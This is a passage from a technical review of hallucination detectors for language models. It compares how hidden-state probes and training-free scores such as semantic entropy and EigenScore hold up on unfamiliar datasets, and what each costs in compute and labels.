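Part of a probe's lead on familiar data may come from learning which subjects the model more often gets wrong, rather than from detecting whether a particular answer is true. The hidden state encodes the question's subject, so a probe can use differences in error rate between subjects, as it can between task types on RAGTruth. A training-free score cannot learn these error rates. Paired data largely rule out this shortcut because each subject has both right and wrong answers, but Liang and colleagues' data do not. A classifier given only the question type would show how much of the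 gain on PopQA the shortcut explains.

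## Whether results carry over to new datasets

Most of the probes compared so far were trained and tested on answers from the same dataset. In real use, a detector has to work on questions that nobody has labelled, so both its AUROC on new data and how far that AUROC has dropped matter. A training-free score can't lose accuracy from training on the wrong dataset, but one with an AUROC of 0.54 on every dataset is still nearly useless.

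The comparison that matters is on the new dataset itself. Call P the AUROC of a probe trained on that dataset, L the amount the probe loses if its training answers come from elsewhere, and G the AUROC of a training-free score there. The training-free score wins when

P − L < G, or equivalently L > P − G

In Li and colleagues' question-answering averages for Llama-3.1-8B, the SAPLMA probe scores 0.81, perplexity 0.76 and EigenScore 0.62. On a new dataset, the probe would have to lose 0.19 to match EigenScore's average, but only 0.05 to match perplexity's. Anyone who claims that training-free methods generalize better should therefore name the method.

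### What a training-free score can lose

Training-free scores still require choosing a cut-off, a direction (whether a high value means a right or wrong answer) and, for most scores, a layer. Choices made on one dataset may not suit another.

The single layer at which LLM-Check's attention score works best varies widely between datasets. For answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Binkowski and colleagues found that it was layer 0 on TriviaQA, SQuAD v2 and NQ-Open, layer 10 on HaluEval-QA, layer 23 on TruthfulQA and layer 29 on CoQA. Using the best layer for each dataset raises the average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.60, but a user with a new dataset can't count on any of that gain.

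Dubanowska and colleagues found a starker case with ReDeEP, whose settings need tuning for each dataset. On Dolly, another set of document-based answers, ReDeEP scored 0.622 with Llama-3-8B when its settings were tuned on Dolly and 0.501 when they were tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, switching to the Dolly settings lowered the score only from 0.754 to 0.723, perhaps because almost any settings pick up the differences between RAGTruth's tasks.

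AUROC does not show whether a cut-off chosen on one dataset will work on another. Yeats and colleagues found that geometric scores vary more with subject than with correctness, which suggests that cut-offs often fail to carry over. For example, a cut-off chosen on history questions may flag nearly every answer about arithmetic, or none.

### Semantic entropy probes against accuracy probes

In 2024, Kossen and colleagues' main argument for semantic entropy probes was that they transfer to new datasets. They compared these probes with accuracy probes, which are trained on correctness labels, using four question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and the biomedical BioASQ).

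On familiar data, the two kinds of probe performed about equally, with average differences between −0.020 and 0.028 depending on the model. On unfamiliar datasets, the semantic entropy probes did better in all six settings, by 0.022 on Llama-2-70B's sentence-length answers and by up to 0.105 on Mistral-7B's short ones. It isn't clear how hard this test was. According to the text, the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other three, but according to a figure caption, they were trained on three and tested on the fourth, which should be easier.

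Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. Uncertainty is a property of the model, so hidden states may represent it more directly than agreement with external reference answers. Accuracy probes may also learn which subjects the model is bad at, which doesn't help once the subjects change.

One of their side experiments supports the first explanation. They trained a probe on TriviaQA questions without supporting passages, then added the passages at test time. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too.

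The sampling methods still did better on the unfamiliar datasets, but they needed ten extra answers per question. So even in this early test, accuracy probes fell behind semantic entropy when the dataset changed. The models are now old, and the labels for short answers were based on word overlap, but later studies have found the same reversal.

### Two sets of results near chance

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their DRIFT probe separately on each of six datasets and tested each version on all six, using Llama-3.3-70B. In the 30 tests where the training and test datasets differed, the mean score was 0.504, and 21 of the scores were between 0.45 and 0.55.

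The best transfer was from HaluEval to HaluBench, at 0.725. This may be because HaluBench takes many of its items from HaluEval, which makes the pair closer to an in-distribution test than it looks. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead present the result as a sign that probes transfer within a regime ("teacher-forced" or "live"), but their own classification puts these two datasets in different regimes. RAGTruth and HaluBench are both "live", yet transfer between them is poor, at 0.307 from RAGTruth to HaluBench and 0.522 the other way.

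Three of the probes transferred to HaluBench score far below 0.5, with 0.307 for the one trained on RAGTruth, 0.327 for MedHallu and 0.346 for the legal set. Their scores do separate right from wrong answers on HaluBench, but with the sign reversed. A reversed score is worse than an uninformative one, because a user who trusted it would mostly discard correct answers.

It is unclear how reliable this table is. Its same-collection scores are lower than the paper's main results on all six collections, not just TruthfulQA and HaluBench. HaluEval has the largest gap, 0.640 against 0.96. The lower figure is close to the 0.62 that DRIFT got on answers the model wrote itself, so the transfer table may use different answers from the main results, but that wouldn't explain the gaps on the other five collections. The MedHallu probe also scores only 0.401 on its own collection, so it has no detection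 ability to carry over to other collections.

The paper can't settle the crossover for EigenScore either, because its EigenScore results are themselves unreliable.

Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B and tested them on SQuAD. Logistic regression scored 0.514, a random forest 0.503, SAPLMA 0.552 and ReDeEP 0.516. They conclude that generalization is not currently achievable.

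The logistic regression result may understate the probe's performance on SQuAD. As in the in-distribution results, the AUROC matches the recall, so it seems to have been computed from yes/no predictions rather than probabilities. The low F1 scores suggest that the probe put most SQuAD answers in one class. If every answer gets the same prediction, an AUROC computed from those predictions is 0.5 even when the underlying probabilities rank the answers perfectly. A bad cut-off could therefore explain part of the failure, and a few labelled SQuAD answers would fix that. SAPLMA also flagged practically every SQuAD answer, but a bad cut-off can't explain its AUROC of 0.552, which must come from the probabilities.

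They also trained probes on one of RAGTruth's three tasks and tested them on another. Logistic regression scored 0.446 to 0.560 on a task it hadn't trained on, but with the same settings it scored only 0.556 to 0.601 on its own task, so its scores had little room to fall. SAPLMA did better on data-to-text when trained on summaries (0.653) than when trained on data-to-text (0.533), but this difference is probably noise because that test set had only 27 correct answers. These experiments show that detectors that are weak on their own task are also weak on others. A test of transfer ought to start with a probe that works on the task it was trained on.

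### Probes that lose less

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from a stronger detector in *ICR Probe*. At each layer, their score compares two distributions over earlier tokens. One is the current token's attention, and the other measures how strongly the update to the current token's hidden state points towards each earlier token's hidden state. A large mismatch suggests that the feedforward part of the layer drove the update. Averaging the score over tokens gives one number per layer, and a small network trained on labels uses these numbers to predict hallucination.

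They sampled 10,000 questions from each of four datasets (HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA), trained on one and tested on the others. They also report semantic entropy on the same datasets, so the crossover is easy to work out. The figures here are averages over the four test datasets, and the second row covers twelve train-test pairs for each model.

| Detector | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
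| ICR Probe, trained on the test dataset | 0.764 | 0.777 |
| ICR Probe, trained on another dataset | 0.685 | 0.714 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.733 | 0.736 |
| Perplexity | 0.651 | 0.596 |
| LLM-Check attention score | 0.538 | 0.550 |

On Llama-3, the probe loses 0.08 on average when it is tested on a new dataset. Its lead over semantic entropy was only 0.03, so it falls behind. Its lead over the attention score was 0.23, so it stays well ahead, and all 24 transferred probes beat the attention score on their test datasets. Semantic entropy and the attention score are both training-free, so whether a training-free method beats the probe on new data depends on which method is used.

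Semantic entropy wins 16 of the 24 comparisons. Four of its eight losses are to probes trained on either HaluEval or HotpotQA and tested on the other. These hardly count as transfer, because HaluEval takes its questions from HotpotQA. On Llama-3, the probe trained on HotpotQA scores higher on HaluEval (0.778) than the one trained on HaluEval (0.760).

Probes transfer worst to TriviaQA. The six transferred probes score 0.566 to 0.629 on Llama-3 and 0.639 to 0.690 on Qwen2.5, and perplexity beats all of them. Zhang and colleagues state that every result exceeds 0.6, but two of the Llama-3 results do not.

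On a third model, Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues report that scores fall on new datasets by an average of 8.6% for the ICR Probe, 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for semantic entropy probes. SAPLMA, which trains on correctness labels, started at 0.781 and the semantic entropy probes at 0.676, so SAPLMA stays about 0.10 ahead on the new datasets. This is hard to reconcile with Kossen and colleagues' finding that probes trained on semantic entropy transfer better than probes trained on correctness labels. The semantic entropy probes may have been at a disadvantage, since Zhang and colleagues describe them as working from tokens before the answer. Either way, these results are a reason not to assume that training on semantic entropy is the safer choice.

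The ICR Probe's own numbers may also be generous, since it did much worse in *OpenHalDet* even without a change of dataset.

Binkowski and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to test how well LapEigvals, their probe on attention maps, transfers to new datasets. Its AUROC dropped about as much as that of the simpler attention probes, but was the highest of the group on every new dataset except TruthfulQA, where all the probes did badly. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's small size or imbalance is to blame. Its popular myths seem at least as likely a cause, since a probe trained on ordinary trivia has had few examples of such confident errors.

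The plot shows the drop in AUROC as a percentage of the original value, which understates it. A fall from 0.85 to 0.68 is a 20% drop, but random guessing gives 0.5, so the probe has lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

### The same probe with nineteen different inputs

The studies so far differ in probes, labels, prompts and models all at once. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed one of these at a time and kept the rest fixed. They took about 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets in three formats: short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes/no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC). They had five models answer the questions and used a linear probe as the standard classifier for all 19 kinds of input.

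On familiar data, the simplest inputs scored highest. The mean score across models and datasets was 0.828 for hidden states averaged over tokens and layers, 0.824 for the Lookback Ratio, and 0.819 for the last hidden state. The Lookback Ratio measures, for each attention head, how much attention goes to the prompt rather than to the answer so far. More elaborate inputs mostly scored lower, such as Internal Variance at 0.756.

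Internal Variance consists of three numbers. The first is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The second, circular variance, measures how much the answer's average hidden state changes direction from layer to layer:

circular variance = 1 − ‖average over layers of h/‖h‖‖

It is 0 if all layers point the same way and 1 if their directions cancel out. The third input is a log-determinant calculated like EigenScore, except that the matrix compares the layers of one answer instead of several sampled answers. Two of the three inputs are therefore single-pass geometric scores, but the probe that combines them needs labels.

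For the transfer tests with Qwen3-8B, Srey and colleagues separated moves between datasets of the same format (TriviaQA to SciQ, say) from moves between formats. A selection of the results:

| What the linear probe sees | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Hidden states, averaged | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last hidden state | 0.792 | 0.603 |
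| Internal Variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Log-determinant across layers | 0.717 | 0.661 |
| Ten largest token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| CoE-R | 0.553 | 0.474 |
| CoE-C | 0.494 | 0.511 |
| Token entropy | 0.389 | 0.421 |

In Srey and colleagues' tests, raw inputs still perform best on new datasets if the format stays the same. If the format changes, Internal Variance does far better than anything else, but the ten largest probabilities do worse than raw hidden states. Their conclusion that structured and compressed inputs hold up better when the data changes is therefore too broad. The improvement comes mainly from the three numbers that make up Internal Variance, and the ranking changed considerably when they repeated the test with Gemma-3-12B. These are also single runs, with about 200 test answers per dataset.

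Testing a method only on datasets with the same format can make it look more robust than it is. The Lookback Ratio has the best score in the first column but is close to chance in the second. It would have looked robust if it had been tested only on a move from TriviaQA to SciQ.

### When the sign doesn't carry over

The lower rows of the table are also evidence about training-free scores, because a linear probe with a single number as input can only keep that number's order or reverse it. If the raw number has an AUROC of A on a test dataset, the probe's AUROC is either A or 1 − A, and the training labels determine only which of the two it is.

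A middling average AUROC on new datasets can come from a mix of good results and results worse than chance. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.75 on every dataset when its direction is right, and therefore 0.25 when its direction is reversed. If the direction chosen from the training data is right four times out of five, the average is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. If it is right half the time, the average is 0.50.

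Srey and colleagues found that probes on circular variance or the log-determinant sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders, depending on which dataset they had trained on. The log-determinant averaged 0.529 on familiar data across the five models, but 0.661 to 0.717 on unfamiliar data with Qwen3-8B. They rightly warn against reading this as an improvement under transfer, because the direction of the ranking was unstable throughout.

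The two Chain-of-Embedding scores, CoE-R and CoE-C, perform close to chance on unfamiliar data, which suggests that no single direction, including the one Wang and colleagues chose, works on every dataset. The comparison is a little unfair because the models here answered without step-by-step reasoning, and the path of the hidden states may hold more information in a long solution.

Training on labels can also make a score less accurate on a new dataset. Probes trained on token entropy average 0.389 when transferred between datasets of the same format, so reversing every probe would have raised the average to 0.611. When a score has a sensible theoretical direction (more uncertainty means more errors), fixing that direction in advance may be safer than learning it from a small dataset.

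### From short questions to open-ended text

Srey and colleagues then tried a much bigger jump. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote texts of up to 512 tokens about 500 people, places and works. One language model split the texts into single factual claims, and another judged whether each claim was true. They compared three groups of detectors:

- probes trained on the short answers to all seven benchmarks, about 7,000 in total;
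- probes trained on 256 labelled claims from one set of biographies;
- training-free scores, including semantic entropy and EigenScore with five samples each.

The table gives average AUROCs over the eight other topics: a second set of biographies, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films.

| Detector | Training data | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
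| Last hidden state | 256 biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Last hidden state | Seven benchmarks | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Internal Variance | 256 biography claims | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
| Internal Variance | Seven benchmarks | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| EigenScore | None | 0.585 | 0.554 | 0.614 |
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Token entropy | None | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |

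This comparison of a geometric score with transferred probes directly tests for a crossover, where a probe leads on the topic it was trained on but falls behind on others. On Qwen3-8B, the last-hidden-state probe trained on biographies scores 0.782 on biographies, compared with 0.623 for EigenScore. On the other topics, the probe falls by 0.162 to 0.620, while EigenScore scores 0.585. The probe loses most of its lead but stays 0.035 ahead, so there is no crossover. On Gemma, the probe also stays ahead on the other topics, by 0.040. On Llama, it is 0.052 behind EigenScore on the other topics, but EigenScore already had a tiny lead on biographies (0.668 to 0.661).

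The probe outperforms EigenScore in 14 of the 24 comparisons, one for each pairing of topic and model, and EigenScore does better in the other 10. EigenScore does worse against Internal Variance trained on the benchmarks, which outperforms it on all three models. However, adapting EigenScore to single claims may have weakened it.

Semantic entropy does much better, beating both probes on the last hidden state by 0.03 to 0.09 with all three models. It beats benchmark-trained Internal Variance on Gemma but loses to it on the other two models. Srey and colleagues fairly conclude that pretrained probes can compete with sampling methods, and those probes don't need the five samples.

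Token entropy needs no labels, yet it matches or slightly beats benchmark-trained Internal Variance on every model, even though entropy is one of that probe's three inputs. On average, the two geometric inputs and about 7,000 labelled answers did not improve on entropy alone. Some other pretrained probes score slightly higher, up to 0.687 on Qwen3-8B, but picking the best of several after seeing the results would raise the score of any family of methods by a similar amount.

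Part of the probes' decline comes from a change in the claims or their labels. The prompts for the two sets of biographies are almost the same, yet on Qwen3-8B 33% of claims are true in the first set and 67% in the second. The judge had reference texts only for the first set, so the labelling standard changed as well as the people described. The hidden-state probe falls from 0.782 on the first set to 0.647 on the second, but semantic entropy also falls, from 0.719 to 0.618. The labels or the claims must therefore have become harder for any detector, and the probe's training can't explain the whole loss of 0.135.

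The direct evidence on geometric scores is therefore thin: one multi-sample score on three models, plus Zhang and colleagues' results for an attention score that doesn't use hidden states. None of these studies compares D-Score or LLM-Check's hidden score with a transferred probe. They provide little support for the idea that geometric scores generalize better than trained probes. Semantic entropy, which isn't a geometric score, often beats transferred probes.

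### Wider training, or a few labels from the new data

Training a probe on many varied datasets may keep it from learning the quirks of any one. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), using more than 40 datasets to look for a single flat boundary between right and wrong answers. Adding more kinds of data improved results on new tasks and domains more than adding more examples of each kind did.

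Srey and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They pooled training data from three formats, but the probe on the last hidden state still scored only 0.551 to 0.587 on open-ended text. The same probe did better when trained on 256 biography claims, a far smaller set that was closer in form to the target text. Seven datasets may be too few, or training on short-answer datasets may not work for claims taken from long texts, however many datasets are used.

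SpikeScore (ICLR 2026) continues the conversation for several simulated turns after the model answers, and measures how abruptly the model's uncertainty jumps between turns. In its developers' experiments, dialogues that began with a hallucination had larger jumps across different domains. They also report that SpikeScore transferred better than the rival methods they tested.

SpikeScore was designed for a task in which a detector learns from one labelled domain and then detects errors in others, so it is not training-free in the sense used here. It also takes substantial compute, because every simulated turn requires generating more text for each answer under test. A fair comparison would be with semantic entropy using the same number of generated tokens.

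A less ambitious remedy is to label some of the new data. In Srey and colleagues' benchmark tests, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers. Networks with hidden layers improved little on linear probes for strong inputs on familiar data, and they generally did worse on unfamiliar data.

The quality of the labels matters more than their number. On SciQ, a ROUGE-L rule, which labels answers by word overlap, agreed with a human annotator on only 55% of answers, while a language model used as a judge agreed on 94%. A probe trained on 200 answers labelled by word overlap could therefore be worse than one trained on 100 answers labelled properly.

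On the biographies, the number of labels a probe needed to match semantic entropy depended on the model. With Qwen3-8B, a linear probe on the last hidden state scored 0.648 after training on 64 labelled claims, 0.724 after 128 and 0.782 after 256. Semantic entropy scored 0.719, so the probe matched it at about 128 labels. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same type of probe scored only 0.661 after 256 labels, below semantic entropy at 0.692 and token entropy at 0.756. Internal Variance reached 0.774 with the same 256 labels, so the choice of input mattered a good deal on that model.

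## What each method costs to run

The choice between collecting a few hundred labels and sampling repeatedly depends on the resources each requires. A detector may need the model to generate extra answers, or to read a finished text in an extra forward pass. It then has to compute a score, and some detectors also need a one-time round of labeling and training.

A language model takes much longer to generate a text than to read it, although both take about the same number of arithmetic operations. It generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before, but it can read all the tokens of a finished text at once.

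### Timings for 100 examples

Li and colleagues timed their detectors with Llama-3.2-3B on a single H800 data-centre GPU. They used up to 100 examples from each of four datasets (ARC-Challenge, CoQA, the mathematics set GSM8K and the programming set MBPP) and averaged the results.

| Method | Extra answers per question | Time for 100 examples | Scoring time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 s | 0.06 ms |
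| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 s | 0.76 ms |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 173.9 s | 0.20 ms |
| EigenScore | 5 | 433.7 s | 7.54 ms |
| Lexical similarity | 5 | 435.3 s | 5.62 ms |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 5 | 441.1 s | 50.81 ms |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 443.8 s | 74.02 ms |

EigenScore takes only about 2% less time than semantic entropy. It replaces the entailment model with a quick matrix calculation, but generating the five samples still takes nearly all the time. SAPLMA needs training, unlike EigenScore, but takes about 1% as long because it works with one answer instead of five.

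EigenScore's 2% time saving would be larger on a faster set-up. The five samples total 224 tokens per question, so the model generated about 52 tokens a second, which is slow for a model this small on such a GPU. If the software generated all five samples in parallel, sampling might take closer to 87 s than 433 s, and the saving would rise to about 10%. Longer answers would shrink it again, because they add more to the sampling time than to the scoring time.

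EigenScore takes about 94 times as long as SAPLMA. A factor of five comes from generating five answers instead of reading one. If the 4.6 s is mainly reading time, the remaining factor of 19 arises mostly because generating text token by token is slower than reading it. A well-run server that handles many requests at once can reduce the second factor but not the first.

The factor of 94 also leaves out the time spent writing the main answer, which the model has to do anyway. At the same speed, 100 main answers would take about 87 s. The total would be about 91 s with SAPLMA and about 520 s with EigenScore, so the whole system would take roughly six times as long with EigenScore as with SAPLMA.

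### Figures in the table that need care

Li and colleagues report an AUROC beside each running time, but these AUROCs are not a sound basis for ranking the detectors. With 100 examples and the paper's usual 60/20/20 split, SAPLMA, a supervised probe, would have had about 60 training answers and 20 test answers per dataset. It scores 0.583 in these small runs, compared with an average of 0.725 on the same four datasets in the main results. Perplexity scores higher in the small runs, at 0.773 compared with 0.673 in the main results. Plotting these AUROCs against running time would make the probe look unfairly weak. The paper's own plot uses the AUROCs from the full evaluation.

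The total time for SAR is also wrong, or at least not comparable. The table lists five extra generations for it, as for the other sampling methods, but a total of only 5.1 s. Scoring takes 55.89 ms per answer, or 5.6 s for 100 answers, so the total probably covers only the scoring of samples reused from another method's run. A comparable total would be about 440 s.

The label-trained version of MIND takes 84.3 s and SAPLMA takes 4.6 s, although both apply a small network to hidden states. MIND's time is close to the estimated time for generating the main answers once, so it probably includes that step, while SAPLMA's probably doesn't.

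In self-evaluation, the model wrote an average of 68 tokens for each verdict, but the score only needs the probability of the word "False", so in principle one forward pass with the right prompt is enough. Verbalized confidence, in which the model states how sure it is, used 3.2 extra tokens and took 10.9 s. Self-evaluation could probably get close to those figures, which matters because self-evaluation was the best label-free choice on the Qwen models.

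### What a single-pass score adds to a forward pass

None of these timings covers a single-pass geometric score, but its cost is easy to estimate. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, a text of 200 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A forward pass needs about two operations per parameter per token:

2 × 8,000,000,000 × 200 ≈ 3 × 10¹²

D-Score and the hidden score can both start from the Gram matrix HᵀH, which holds the dot product of every pair of tokens' hidden states. It has 200 × 200 entries, and each takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions:

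200 × 200 × 2 × 4,096 ≈ 3 × 10⁸

That is about 0.01% of the forward pass for one layer, or 0.3% for all 32 layers. Finding the eigenvalues of a 200 × 200 matrix adds less than that. The share grows with length, reaching about 0.1% per layer at 2,000 tokens.

A logistic-regression probe needs a single dot product of 4,096 numbers, or about 8,000 operations. The original SAPLMA network takes about 2 million, less than 1% of the work for the Gram matrix. A single-pass geometric score therefore avoids the need for labels but takes no less compute to run than a probe. Both methods need the model's hidden states, which requires an extra forward pass unless the serving software can save them while the model writes its answer.

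Raimondi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the computation for D-Score further. D-Score counts only the singular values near the largest, so a program can find the leading ones by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by H and Hᵀ, and stop once the values fall below the cut-off. For a text of 200 tokens, however, 100 of these double multiplications take as much computation as the whole Gram matrix. At ten iterations per value, the method reduces computation only if the D-Score is below about ten. This limit rises in proportion to the length of the text, so the method is more useful for long texts.

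Operation counts can also greatly underestimate running time. Sriramanan and colleagues measured 2.72 s per passage for the hidden score over all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, against 0.22 s for the attention score. The difference is about 0.08 s per layer, which is more than a third of the attention score's entire time, rather than the 0.01% suggested by the operation count. They used a full singular value decomposition, whose many small sequential steps make poor use of a GPU. Computing the Gram matrix first should be much faster, but it squares the singular values, and rounding errors can then be larger than the smallest ones. This could distort the hidden score, which uses their logarithms, but it does little harm to D-Score, which doesn't use them.

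### "Up to 45x and 450x"

Sriramanan and colleagues advertise speed-ups of up to 45 and 450 times. They timed the methods on FAVA-Annotation with Llama-2-7B on one A5000, a workstation GPU. The two headline numbers match the attention score's advantage over the FAVA model, a fine-tuned Llama-2 that marks errors in a text, and over EigenScore. The hidden score's advantage is much smaller:

| Compared with | Time per passage | Attention score is faster by | Hidden score is faster by |
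|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA model | 9.71 s | 44 times | 3.6 times |
| SelfCheckGPT (prompt version) | 75.87 s | 345 times | 28 times |
| EigenScore | 97.64 s | 444 times | 36 times |

So the 450 figure does not apply to scores based on the geometry of hidden states. In practice, the hidden score would be faster than the last column suggests, because a user would compute it at one chosen layer instead of 32. That might take about 0.3 s, which would make it over 300 times faster than EigenScore.

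These ratios depend heavily on the number of samples. Sriramanan and colleagues used 20 extra responses per prompt in their accuracy tests, and presumably timed the same number. Because sampling takes most of the time, using EigenScore's original ten samples would halve the attention score's speed advantage to about 220 times, and using five, as Li and colleagues did, would reduce it to about 110 times. Generating samples in parallel would reduce the advantage further.

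EigenScore is also 22 s slower than SelfCheckGPT in Sriramanan and colleagues' timings, which is odd. The prompt version of SelfCheckGPT has to query a language model for each sentence and each sample, while EigenScore only needs a small matrix calculation. With the same samples, EigenScore should be faster, as it is in Li and colleagues' timings. The two methods' sampling times must therefore differ, but Sriramanan and colleagues don't explain why.

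The 0.22 s probably includes the forward pass of the model that processes the text. Asking the model whether a passage is correct takes 0.17 s, and that also requires processing the passage. The comparison therefore seems fair for someone who uses a substitute model to check a closed model's answers. They also have to keep the substitute in memory, which takes about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter.

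The attention score needs extra memory. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so the full attention maps for 1,000 tokens take about 2 GB. Fast attention software avoids storing these maps, so a deployed system would have to turn it off or add code that computes only the diagonal entries.

### Speed claims for probes

*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes on hidden states perform about as well as multi-sample methods on long texts while using up to 100 times fewer floating-point operations. The tests included models of up to 405 billion parameters.

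A factor of 100 is plausible for long texts. If a 300-token text makes 20 claims and a method samples five 30-token answers about each, the model must generate 3,000 extra tokens, ten times the length of the original text. The probe can reduce computation further if a smaller model reads the text, which Han and colleagues also tried. An 8-billion-parameter model reading the text needs about 2% of the operations per token that a 405-billion-parameter model needs to write it. But "up to" marks the best case, and the ratio of waiting times can differ from the ratio of operations. On the short answers in Li and colleagues' test, five samples took 94 times as long as one reading pass, although they need at most about five times the operations.

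Hussain and Kantarcioglu report times per prompt for Llama-3.3-70B of 111 ms for SAPLMA, 222 ms for HalluShift, 1,191 ms for DRIFT and 3,377 ms for LT-SVD, a detector based on singular values, but these figures are less precise than they look. HalluShift is one cosine between two vectors, and their SAPLMA is one dot product. Either should take well under a millisecond, as SAPLMA does in Li and colleagues' test, even with a larger network. The reported times may include fitting the probes or moving stored data, so they aren't evidence that a geometric score is slower to run than a probe, or that DRIFT is ten times slower than SAPLMA.

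The paper also reports a shared time of 9.6 ms per prompt for extracting hidden states, after 15.6 s for loading the model. But 15.6 s divided by the 1,634 TruthfulQA prompts is 9.5 ms, and a table caption describes both figures as the time to load data from disk. The 9.6 ms is therefore almost certainly the loading time spread over the prompts, so the reported times leave out the forward pass of a 70-billion-parameter model.

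The paper estimates that SelfCheckGPT takes about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt. At that rate, 500 prompts would take 83 GPU-hours, or more than ten hours even on all eight of the GPUs used. This conflicts with the paper's claim that EigenScore is the slowest baseline, at about six hours per 500-prompt collection. EigenScore's time works out to 43 seconds per prompt, which is more believable for ten samples from a model of this size.

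### Getting more from fewer samples

If sampling takes nearly all the time, taking fewer samples would make detection faster, but ordinary semantic entropy works poorly with small samples. If two answers agree, the entropy is 0, which implies that the model would always give that answer, even though a third might differ.

The Bayesian estimator from Ciosek and colleagues corrects this. It starts from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities, here those of the groups), updates it with the samples and averages the entropy over the result. For K possible groups, with N samples of which cⱼ fall in group j, the estimate is

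expected entropy = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σ [(cⱼ + α) / (N + Kα)] · ψ(cⱼ + α + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm, and α sets the strength of the starting assumption. With two possible groups and α = 1, two samples that agree give 0.46 nats instead of 0, and five that agree give 0.35. The estimate approaches zero only as the evidence builds up.

The method also uses the probability that the model gave to each answer. If the model wrote "Paris" with probability 0.95, the group of answers that mean Paris must have a probability of at least 0.95. With two groups, the entropy can then be no higher than 0.20 nats. This limit makes the estimate useful even with a single sample, which needs no entailment model because there are no other answers to compare it with. The constraint requires a numerical average in place of the formula, but this takes very little compute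 compared with generating an answer.

In practice, nobody knows the number of possible groups in advance, so Ciosek and colleagues estimate its distribution from 200 training prompts. These prompts need sampled answers but no correctness labels.

These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B, where "ordinary" is the length-adjusted version of semantic entropy:

| Dataset | Ordinary, 2 samples | Bayesian, 2 samples | Ordinary, 5 samples | Bayesian, 5 samples |
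|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.708 | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.792 |
| Natural Questions | 0.649 | 0.728 | 0.733 | 0.760 |
| SQuAD | 0.621 | 0.664 | 0.705 | 0.710 |
| SVAMP | 0.771 | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.870 |

With two samples, the Bayesian version comes within 0.01 of the ordinary version with five samples on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but falls short by 0.02 on SVAMP and 0.04 on SQuAD. With five samples, the Bayesian version loses most of its advantage.

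The gains are less useful on the largest model tested, Mistral-Small with 24 billion parameters. With two samples on Natural Questions, the Bayesian version scores 0.705, while asking the model whether its answer is true scores 0.731. On SQuAD, the answer's plain likelihood also beats it, 0.698 to 0.667.

Ciosek and colleagues also let the number of samples vary. Their method keeps sampling until the variance of its entropy estimate is small enough, so it uses fewer samples on clear cases than on hard ones. (The paper prints this stopping rule with the inequality reversed.) Varying the number of samples saves compute but may make the user wait longer, because the program has to check each sample before requesting another and so can't generate them all in parallel.

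Overall, they report that their method reaches the same AUROC with 59% of the samples. If sampling time falls in proportion, semantic entropy would take about 2.6 s per question instead of 4.4 s in Li and colleagues' set-up. That reduction is worthwhile for someone committed to sampling, but the method would still be much slower than SAPLMA, which takes 0.046 s.

Sampling for only some questions could save more time. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest screening answers with a fast detector, then checking the ones it flags against retrieved documents, which is slower. Semantic entropy could also serve as the slower check. If perplexity or a probe screened every answer and sent the most doubtful 20% on to semantic entropy, the average time per answer would be about 0.046 + 0.2 × 4.44 = 0.93 s. However, confident errors that the first screen missed would never reach the slower check.

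### When training pays for itself

A semantic entropy probe requires sampling during training but not when it scores answers. Li and colleagues list a version trained on semantic entropy, like the original, at 452.9 s for 100 examples, the highest total in their table. That time is spent preparing the training data. Once trained, the probe takes 0.87 ms to score an answer, plus a forward pass if the hidden states aren't already available.

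The break-even point is easy to work out. If semantic entropy costs 4.44 s per question and the trained probe costs about 0.05 s, then N training questions pay for themselves after

N × 4.44 / (4.44 − 0.05) ≈ 1.01 × N

questions. A probe trained on 1,000 questions thus saves compute from about the 1,010th question onwards. If training uses ten samples per question, as Kossen and colleagues did, and the alternative is semantic entropy with five, break-even comes after roughly 2,000. Someone who already runs semantic entropy can train the probe on past questions and pay almost nothing extra, provided they kept the hidden states.

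The cost of labels is harder to estimate because it depends on who supplies them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best TruthfulQA scores with about 250 labels. Obeso and colleagues used 2,000 annotated long texts for each of three additional models, and a language model with web search checked the entities in every text.

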